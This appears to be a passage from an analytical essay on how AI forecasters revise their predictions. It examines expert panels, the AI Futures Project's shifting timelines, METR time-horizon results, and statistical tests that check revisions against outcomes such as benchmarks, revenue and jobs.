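A rise four standard errors from zero shows that these people gave higher answers on average than they had nine months earlier, but it is almost no evidence of whether they were rational to do so. Their answers would rise together if they were responding properly to surprising news, and also if they were getting carried away by the same headlines.

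On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result for Mythos. The longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability had roughly doubled since the survey opened, from 1.5 hours to 3.1. The institute could compare the revisions of people who answered before and after that date. Since it would compare each person with her own earlier answer, the comparison wouldn't be biased just because late responders had always given higher forecasts. It would be biased if they also tended to revise differently, for example because busy people both answer late and think less about their answers.

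### What the panel could add

The easiest improvement would be to measure the noise directly, as Augenblick and Lazarus did for option prices. If the institute asked 100 panellists the same question again two or three weeks later, it could estimate the variance of the noise with a standard error of about 14% of its value. If the two answers typically differed by half a level, noise would contribute about 0.25 to the average squared revision of 0.87. The institute could also use the estimate to work out how much regression to the mean to expect.

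The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models give weekly estimates of the probability of various catastrophes. At that rate, a single question would take about 20 months to supply the 85 pairs of revisions needed to detect a correlation of 0.3. This would test how AI models update, though, and human experts may update differently. If the institute replaced old models with new ones, it would also have to treat the replacement as a change in the panel's membership.

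The human panel will need more time. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat many questions from the second year onwards. A third answer to the question about society would give up to 264 pairs of revisions, but if panellists' revisions have a correlation of 0.2, these would be only as informative as about 23 independent pairs. Passing 85 independent pairs would take six waves. At nine-month intervals, six waves would take almost four years, and the institute has committed to three.

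A researcher could reduce the problem by subtracting the panel's average revision from each person's. This removes the effect of news that moved everyone equally, and the remaining differences show whether people whose forecasts rose more than the others' in one interval also had larger rises in the next. But it would miss a delay that the whole panel shared.

The choice of questions matters as much as the number of repeats. The institute does not intend to decide which level of Silver's scale proved right, because it considers the question inherently subjective, so nobody can win an accuracy prize for it and there is no penalty for careless answers. Forecasts of AI companionship would be easier to check. The median expert expected 30% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2040, up from 6% in 2025. Panellists answer such questions with a median and quartiles, but asking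 for the probability that the share will exceed 30% would suit the tests better, because medians can drift predictably.

Asking panellists where AI stands on the scale today would also help. In their written reasons from the first wave, panellists with low forecasts often put current AI at level 5 or 6, while some with high forecasts thought it had already reached level 8 in rich countries. These people may disagree about what the levels mean as well as about the future. If a panellist later raises her answers for both today and 2040 by one level, she may have noticed a real change in society or may be reading the scale more generously. Comparing her two written explanations could show which, particularly if the later one names something that happened in between.

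Random assignment would be the best way to study the effect of news. One group could read a summary of a new finding before answering, and a second could read it afterwards. Both groups would have seen the same headlines in previous months, so common shocks would cancel out when their forecasts are compared. A third group could read a prominent story with no new evidence before answering. If its members also raised their forecasts, that would suggest news salience, meaning that the story's prominence alone had moved them.

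With 132 people in each half and revisions as variable as before, such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.31 levels, which is more than the experts' answers moved in nine months. Splitting the 1,400 members of the public in two would lower the detectable effect to about 0.13 if their revisions are similarly variable, but the public may respond to news differently from experts. Asking people immediately before and after they read the summary would probably also make smaller effects detectable, since little else could change their answers in between.

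Experiments of this kind are feasible. Dalkey and colleagues found in 1970 that adding a relevant fact to the feedback in a Delphi survey improved people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested different default values and answer orders in its survey, and plans to vary the wording of questions. In an earlier institute project, 22 people tried to resolve their disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. However, because the groups differed in opinion from the start, comparing them could not isolate the effect of a particular piece of evidence.

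The panel has also begun to collect answers that will later show whether people revise their forecasts as much as they expected to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 95 if it was rapid. Suppose a panellist gave those two answers and an overall forecast of 89 years. If she agrees in 2030 that progress has been rapid but raises her forecast only to 90, she will have raised it by one year when her earlier answers implied six. Other news about health might explain the difference for one person or one question, but a similar shortfall across many unrelated questions would be evidence of slow updating.

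## The AI Futures Project: forecasters who publish each revision and its reasons

A few forecasters explain each of their revisions at length, so readers can check whether the forecasters learned something about the world or only changed how they think about it. The AI Futures Project is a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Since then Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have moved their forecast dates later and then earlier.

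### Which milestone, and which kind of date

The group's posts use several milestones. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The 2025 scenario used a slightly harder version, the superhuman coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group uses "general AI" to mean a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

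| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| General AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| General AI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
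| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | about the end of 2028 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's timeline shortened between August and November 2026. Both posts point to 2027, but as the first column shows, the November date is for a harder milestone, which he had expected about a year later.

Newspapers made a different mistake, confusing the most likely year with the median. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch, Kokotajlo's most likely year for the intelligence explosion was 2027, but his median was already 2028 and other members' medians were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose someone gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but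 the median falls in 2029.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that several newspapers compared its old most likely year with a new median or a new model's output. Kokotajlo's median for general AI had moved by about two and a half years, but the delay looks about a year longer when measured from 2027, the old most likely year. Some newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the group's website that came from Lifland's settings.

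### Sorting the reasons

The group's stated reasons fall into three kinds:

| Revision | New data | Changed model | Changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, later | Progress slower than in the scenario | AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | More trust in the model than in intuition |
| April 2026, earlier | Results for three new AI models | Revised version of METR's test | Automated Coder requires less than thought |
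| August 2026, slightly earlier | Anthropic staff report faster coding | Two more methods of dating the Automated Coder | How far to discount what staff report |
| November 2026, earlier | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Only simulations that match the estimate count | How far to trust the estimate |

Only the first column records news about the world. The proof that the direction of rational revisions can't be predicted assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything her evidence implies. Real forecasters haven't, so a forecaster who finds a mistake in her model can move a date by years without any news. Such corrections may be sensible, but they aren't evidence that AI or society changed between two forecasts.

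In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with whom he broadly agreed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, in which AI might by then have been completing eight-hour software tasks half the time. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. A forecaster can therefore move a date later while AI progress is speeding up, if they had expected it to speed up more.

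The group's forecast changed mostly because it revised its model, not because of new data. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that with Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated, because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a programming error. Another year came from treating the computing power needed for experiments as a separate limit, and another from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The last year came from changes to the settings, including 0.6 years because AI's progress on long tasks had been slower than predicted, which is the only part of the shift that clearly reflects new measurements.

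Lifland's own forecast moved less than his model's output. In April 2025 he forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, later than the model's date, because he suspected the model contained undiscovered mistakes. When such mistakes were found, his forecast had already allowed for some of their effect. A test for momentum in a group's revisions should therefore use the dates its members believe rather than those its models produce.

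The next revision relied more on data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in coding over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected. They used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

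Part of that change came from remeasuring old systems. *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones, which made the estimated trend faster. The better measurement is informative, but it does not mean progress had sped up since the last forecast.

Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one year, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The reduction is smaller if the doublings speed up, as the group tends to assume. His median moved by about a year and a half in total, so as much as a third of the revision may have come from his impression of one product.

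In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If $u$ is the speed-up now, $u^*$ is the speed-up at which coding counts as automated, and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo chose a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These values give about 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's employees had reported a speed-up of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, but he discounted their figure because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Using it would have made the date eight months earlier, a difference about as large as his whole August revision.

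The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became more confident. But each person chose the settings for all three of his methods, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent forecasters would. The August post also clarified that, from then on, the dates would assume AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. Some members had already assumed this, but any who had allowed for government restrictions could now give earlier dates without having learned anything.

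### November: a surprise with a chance below 4%

The largest revision followed a report by METR, whose team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's main result, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), was that a score combining many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

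If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took 1.7 as their estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development down.

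A large revision after an unlikely event can be rational. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Suppose he had also seen a 4% chance of a surprise that would raise this to 90%. To keep his overall probability at 50%, he would have to lower his forecast to about 48.3% if the surprise didn't come, so that the 96% chance of losing 1.7 points balanced the 4% chance of gaining 40.

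However, the 4% also affects how much to believe the estimate. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely to appear when the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as when it is lower, the odds of a speed-up that large rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of only 29%. The report would have to be 24 times as likely for the probability to reach 50%.

The strength of the evidence is hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. With 1.4 and the same 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3.

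If the speed-up is real, it is also evidence against the model, which gave it only a 4% chance. Suppose Kokotajlo had been 70% confident in his model, and thought a speed-up of 1.7 had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. The probability that the model is right and the speed-up occurs is then 0.7 × 0.04, or 0.028, and the probability that the model is wrong and the speed-up occurs is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. His confidence in the model should therefore fall from 70% to 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.06), or about 32%.

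This matters because one of the group's November forecasts came from the same model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7, and these gave a median of February 2027. They looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, the latest based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. "Probably in 2027" is a reasonable summary of those dates if the 1.7 is about right. If the true figure is 1.3, the case for so large a revision is much weaker.

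Some of the surprise should also have come earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic published figures showing that its score had risen by 28.8 points a year since the release of Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 15.5 before. That is 1.86 times as fast, close to METR's November figure of 1.9. Yet in August the group's model still used a rate of 15 points a year for a similar public index. The group had some reason for caution, because the April estimate depended heavily on one new model. Moving the assumed start of the acceleration to the next release raised the ratio from 1.86 to 4.28.

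In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the November revisions go in the right direction, but that many of them only make up for a failure to update months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some people are now going too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Both complaints can be true of the same revision if the forecaster ignored months of evidence and then trusted one report completely.

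METR added several more months of data, confirmation from an outside evaluator, and the 80% figure. That figure turns faster progress into a feedback loop, but it has much less public evidence behind it than the 1.9 figure.

### Changing direction

The April 2026 post has the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasters who only ever revise in one direction invite suspicion, but reversals can come from over-reaction as well as from sound judgment. Someone who treats every slow season as a lasting slowdown and every impressive model as a lasting acceleration will keep changing direction.

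Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved away and back roughly once, which is weak evidence on whether its revisions reflect real change or noise. A reader of an essay by Joe Carlsmith worked out how often a rational forecaster can swing between two probabilities. If she is at 20%, the chance that she ever reaches 30% is at most 20/30, or two-thirds, because otherwise her average future probability would be above 20%. By the same reasoning applied to the opposite event, the chance of going from 30% back to 20% is at most 70/80, or seven-eighths. One round trip therefore has a probability of up to 58%, while the probability of ten in a row is less than half a percent.

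The stated reasons are more informative than the reversal itself. The largest single reason the group moved its dates later in 2025 was that it had lowered its estimate of AI's effect on research. Less than a year later, the evidence seemed to contradict the lower estimate. By the group's calculation, METR's estimate puts the effect about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The lower estimate therefore looks like an over-reaction that the group then had to reverse. But the old model did contain mistakes, and correcting them wasn't an over-reaction just because the old answer may turn out to be closer to the truth.

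### Moving together

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. A chart published in April 2026 follows people who gave at least two dated forecasts of general AI under roughly similar definitions. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, most moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The Metaculus community's forecast also moved later that year. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier.

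If ten people revised independently and each was equally likely to move either way, all ten would move in the same direction only once in 512 times. They did not revise independently, though, because they were watching the same models and the same METR results. Even people who never read one another's forecasts would mostly have moved together. In November the common shock was METR's report, which, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, moved many people to earlier dates. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

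The chart also exaggerates the agreement. It groups forecasts into four periods, and its maker had to decide which definitions were similar enough to compare. People who reconsider a forecast and keep the same date have little reason to announce it, so the chart probably leaves out many of these cases.

These forecasters seem to influence one another. Lifland recalls that in 2024 he moved his forecast earlier at least partly because he had spent time around people who expected AI sooner. In August 2026 Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months instead of the roughly 3.6 months he calculated from Anthropic's surveys, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. This is not herding if those opinions contain information he lacks, but it can still mislead a reader who treats the three men's forecasts as independent evidence. The forecasts can't be tested for herding until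 the outcomes are known.

### Moving before the evidence arrives

The chart's maker saw how other people had revised their forecasts, which gave him an idea of how he might soon revise his own. He took this as a reason to revise immediately. Carlsmith made this argument more carefully in a 2023 essay about the risk that AI causes a catastrophe.

He had accepted the arguments for that risk years before he felt any worry, because the danger seemed abstract. His worry grew when AI models that people could talk to made it seem real. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing that it will be terrible, but who feel it only in the trenches. If they knew beforehand what the trenches would be like, arriving there should not change their opinion of war. Similarly, someone who can already predict that AI will be far more capable in a few years, and that encountering it will frighten her, should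 be about as worried now as she expects to be then.

The argument puts limits on how confident a sceptic can be that she will stay one. Let $p$ be her present probability of catastrophe and $q$ the chance that it will one day reach $k$ times that level. Since $p$ must equal the average of her future probabilities, and none of them can be negative,

$$p \ge q\,k\,p \quad\text{and so}\quad q \le \frac{1}{k}$$

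A forecaster who gives an event a 1% probability should therefore see at most a 50% chance that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. If she thinks the next few models are quite likely to raise her estimate to 10%, then 1% is too low.

She may still be more likely to become more worried than less, just as the forecast for the politician who must avoid gaffes rises in most weeks. Carlsmith accepts such cases, but he also expects evidence to move people towards the truth on the whole. He therefore thinks that someone who believes the risk is small but grows more worried year after year should ask whether she has made a mistake.

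Readers of the essay replied that evidence can point away from the truth for a long time. For example, someone drifting towards a waterfall, unsure whether there is one, grows more confident with every quiet mile that there isn't. Another reply was that people learning about slow processes can revise in one direction for years without error, as Farmer and colleagues argued about interest rates. That is a good defence of a past record of growing worry, but it does not help someone who already expects, on average, to be more worried next year.

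A more serious limit is that the argument assumes the later opinion will be better. If a person foresees that a month of alarming headlines will frighten her more than their content justifies, she has no reason to become frightened in advance. She should plan to discount the fear when it comes. Carlsmith would have her revise her opinion now because he thinks that seeing capable AI corrects a failure of imagination. But seeing it may only add excitement, and when a panel's answers rise, it is likewise unclear which has happened. One way to tell is to ask what she expects to learn. Expecting that models will be able to do a week's work unaided is a reason to revise now, but expecting that everyone will be talking about AI is not.

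In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that private information pushed him towards earlier dates and that he expected his next update to go in that direction, but he left his median where the model put it. By Carlsmith's argument, he should have moved it at once. The following April, he moved it about a year and a half earlier. His delay is partly defensible, because median dates can drift predictably, and so can forecasts that include a margin for caution, which he had said he favoured. The reasons he listed in April were mostly test results that nobody had seen in December, so it is unclear from the posts how much of the revision he had foreseen.

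## Benchmarks, revenue and jobs: checking revisions against what happened

Suppose in 2025 a panel expects AI to handle 20% of a ministry's casework in 2027, and a year later it raises this to 30%. The revision may reflect good evidence or mere excitement, and we can't tell which from the two forecasts alone, but the outcome can help. If AI handles 40% of the casework in 2027, the panel was right to revise upwards but didn't go far enough. If AI handles 26%, the panel went too far, and if AI handles 15%, it should have revised downwards. One outcome may be luck, but luck averages out over many unrelated questions. The regression of errors on revisions measures whether the panel tends to revise too little or too much, and a positive slope means the revisions were too small.

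That regression needs two forecasts and an outcome for each question. Most AI questions with known outcomes have only one published forecast, so they show more about how high or low people's expectations were than about how people revised them.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The standard test for single forecasts comes from *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* by Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969). It regresses the outcome $Y$ on the forecast $F$:

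$$Y = \alpha + \beta F + v$$

For good forecasts, $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ is 1, and the test checks both at once. If forecasters are always 5 points too low, $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 1. If they predict rises of 10, 20 and 30 points on three kinds of question, and the actual rises average 15, 20 and 25, then $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.5. These forecasts vary too much between questions, as would happen if the forecasters over-reacted to what they knew about each one. A slope ($\beta$) above 1 means the forecasts vary too little. The Congressional Budget Office's slopes of 0.94, 0.03 and −0.42 came from a regression of this kind.

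The average squared error then splits into three parts, where $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes:

$$E[(Y-F)^2] = \big(E[Y-F]\big)^2 + (1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F) + (1-r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The average squared error of a set of forecasts has three parts: bias, error from the wrong slope, and error that would remain even if the forecasters corrected both. Mincer and Zarnowitz measured these parts in business forecasts of the American economy between 1953 and 1963. In one set, the forecasts of national output averaged $447.3 billion, while actual output averaged $458.1 billion. Bias made up 39% of the average squared error and the wrong slope 5%. For the same group's forecasts of consumer spending, bias made up 76%. These forecasters could have done better by adding their average past error to each new forecast, as long as the economy kept behaving the same way.

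### Forecasts for 2025

The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
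| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

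On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, results exceeded forecasts by an average of 6.6 points, mostly because of Cybench. Regressing the actual gains on the predicted gains gives a slope of 2.0, which suggests that the predicted gains varied too little between benchmarks. But several weeks after the survey opened, its organisers updated some of the starting scores to include OpenAI's o3 model. With the original scores (55% for SWE-bench and 2% for FrontierMath), the slope is −0.4. Four questions are far too few to estimate a slope, and these four are not independent, because the same new models improved all the scores.

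Respondents underestimated revenue the most. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Public concern, by contrast, hardly rose, although the median respondent had expected it to more than quadruple and some had thought that job losses and safety worries would push it up sharply. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how soon everyone else will care about it.

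### Results that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has few final results so far, but AI has already passed several of its forecasts. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

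A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is just above 14%, but luck probably helped the best of many models get its score. Todd, a panel member, gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025.

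On FrontierMath, Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most panellists' forecasts. By September, the best score was 94%. But the benchmark had changed since the forecasts. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems that June and removed twelve, and scores rose across the board. Some of the old errors had probably caused correct answers to be marked wrong, so the 94% isn't fully comparable with the forecasts. Progress was still very fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the corrected version's hardest tier.

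The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3.1 hours. In November, METR published results for a new set of tasks, and in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling at that rate since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the median expert's forecast.

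Revenue has also exceeded the forecasts again. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Early results like these are biased toward showing that forecasts were too low. A record score can prove a forecast too low on any day, but no one can know that a forecast was too high until its deadline. A list of 2026 forecasts scored in October will therefore contain too many underestimates. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, for example, may still turn out too high. Epoch AI avoided this problem by waiting until 2025 was over to do its review, which found a more mixed record.

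AI progress has been slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, which allows a rare check on a forecast revision. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027, about a year and a half later. Kokotajlo had pushed back his median date for general AI by about two and a half years, which suggests that he revised in the right direction but too far. He has since reversed much of the change. However, he and Lifland also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would justify a longer delay, and it is too early to tell whether they were right.

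### The 2022 tournament

The longest test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities that the forecasters gave to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
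|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 based on the experts'. But improvements in language models produced all four, so this was closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. A superforecaster who understood this could have put the chance of all four as high as 2.3%.

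The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. A new AI model can raise a benchmark score on the day it is released, while cheap hydrogen requires years of investment and construction. AI's effects on society may likewise take years.

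In the tournament, accuracy on these questions showed no correlation with opinions about long-term risks. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A good record on benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's views about society in 2040.

### Work, jobs and output

AI use at work has grown more steadily than AI test scores. The panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a forecasting site. Todd puts the figure for the end of 2025 at 5.7%.

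The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports on a quarterly survey of American workers. The assisted share rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The forecast for 2025 was therefore about the level the survey had already measured a year earlier. If the share keeps growing by the same number of points each year, it will reach about 12% in late 2030, or about 19% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Both paths give 8% or 9% at the end of 2027, so the next deadline will hardly help to decide between them.

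The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over the same period. Workers estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6%. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, at work or outside it, up ten percentage points from a year before.

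These gains had not produced large effects on employment or national output by late 2026. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, had expected this. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis of large companies by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that neither profit margins nor inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen outside the seven largest technology companies.

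AI may have affected some groups of workers in ways that national totals don't show. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to March 2026. One American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so AI may not have been the cause.

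Forecasters who expected small effects by 2026 were right, but that is little help in judging who is right about 2040. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s and someone who expects it never to do so could both have predicted an ordinary labour market in 2026. The absence of large effects is evidence only against people who expected them by now.

### How far capability supports claims about society

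Experts can expect AI to improve quickly without expecting the economy to change much. Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61.4% on average, yet the median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above official projections. Even if progress were rapid, experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing only about half of the fall. Most of the disagreement about the long run was about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would exist.

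This makes it possible to calculate how much a revision about capability should change a forecast about society. Let $p$ be the chance of rapid AI progress, and let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be a panellist's forecasts of labour-force participation with and without it. Her overall forecast is $pS_1 + (1-p)S_0$. If $p'$ is the new value of $p$, and $\Delta$ stands for the change between two waves, her revision is

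$$\Delta S = (S_1-S_0)\,\Delta p + p'\,\Delta S_1 + (1-p')\,\Delta S_0$$

Only the first term comes from news about capability. Suppose she expects 55% with rapid progress and 60% without it, and impressive benchmark results raise her $p$ from 20% to 40%. Her overall forecast should fall from 59% to 58%. If she lowers it to 56%, the other two points have to come from a change in what she thinks AI will do to employment. Benchmarks are poor evidence for that change, so she should be able to point to something about employers, wages or laws. A panel that collected $p$, $S_1$ and $S_0$ in every wave could separate these parts for each member.

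Benchmarks provide little evidence about jobs, partly because test tasks differ from real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and mostly suitable for automatic scoring. An eight-hour task is one that would take a new recruit or an outside contractor eight hours, not a day's work for an experienced employee. AI also did much worse when METR judged its work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

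METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

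Effects need not always lag far behind capability. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Mathematicians can adopt a tool without asking an employer or changing a law, and they can check a proof. A ministry that wants to automate benefit decisions has to deal with procurement, courts and trade unions. An expert who raises her forecast for a particular institution because models have improved should therefore explain how that institution will come to use them.

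### Questions that never resolve

We can't directly check forecasts of the slow changes that matter most against outcomes, because nobody will announce that people have lost influence over their institutions. One way around this is to settle the question with a poll. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its own panellists will agree that general AI exists, and the median expert says 2050, if it happens this century. But if panellists' opinions follow the headlines, the same headlines can change both the forecast and the poll result used to judge it.

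Such questions are also easy to misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a question that asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. A panellist who is certain progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of her colleagues to choose another description, would appear to give moderate progress only a 70% chance.

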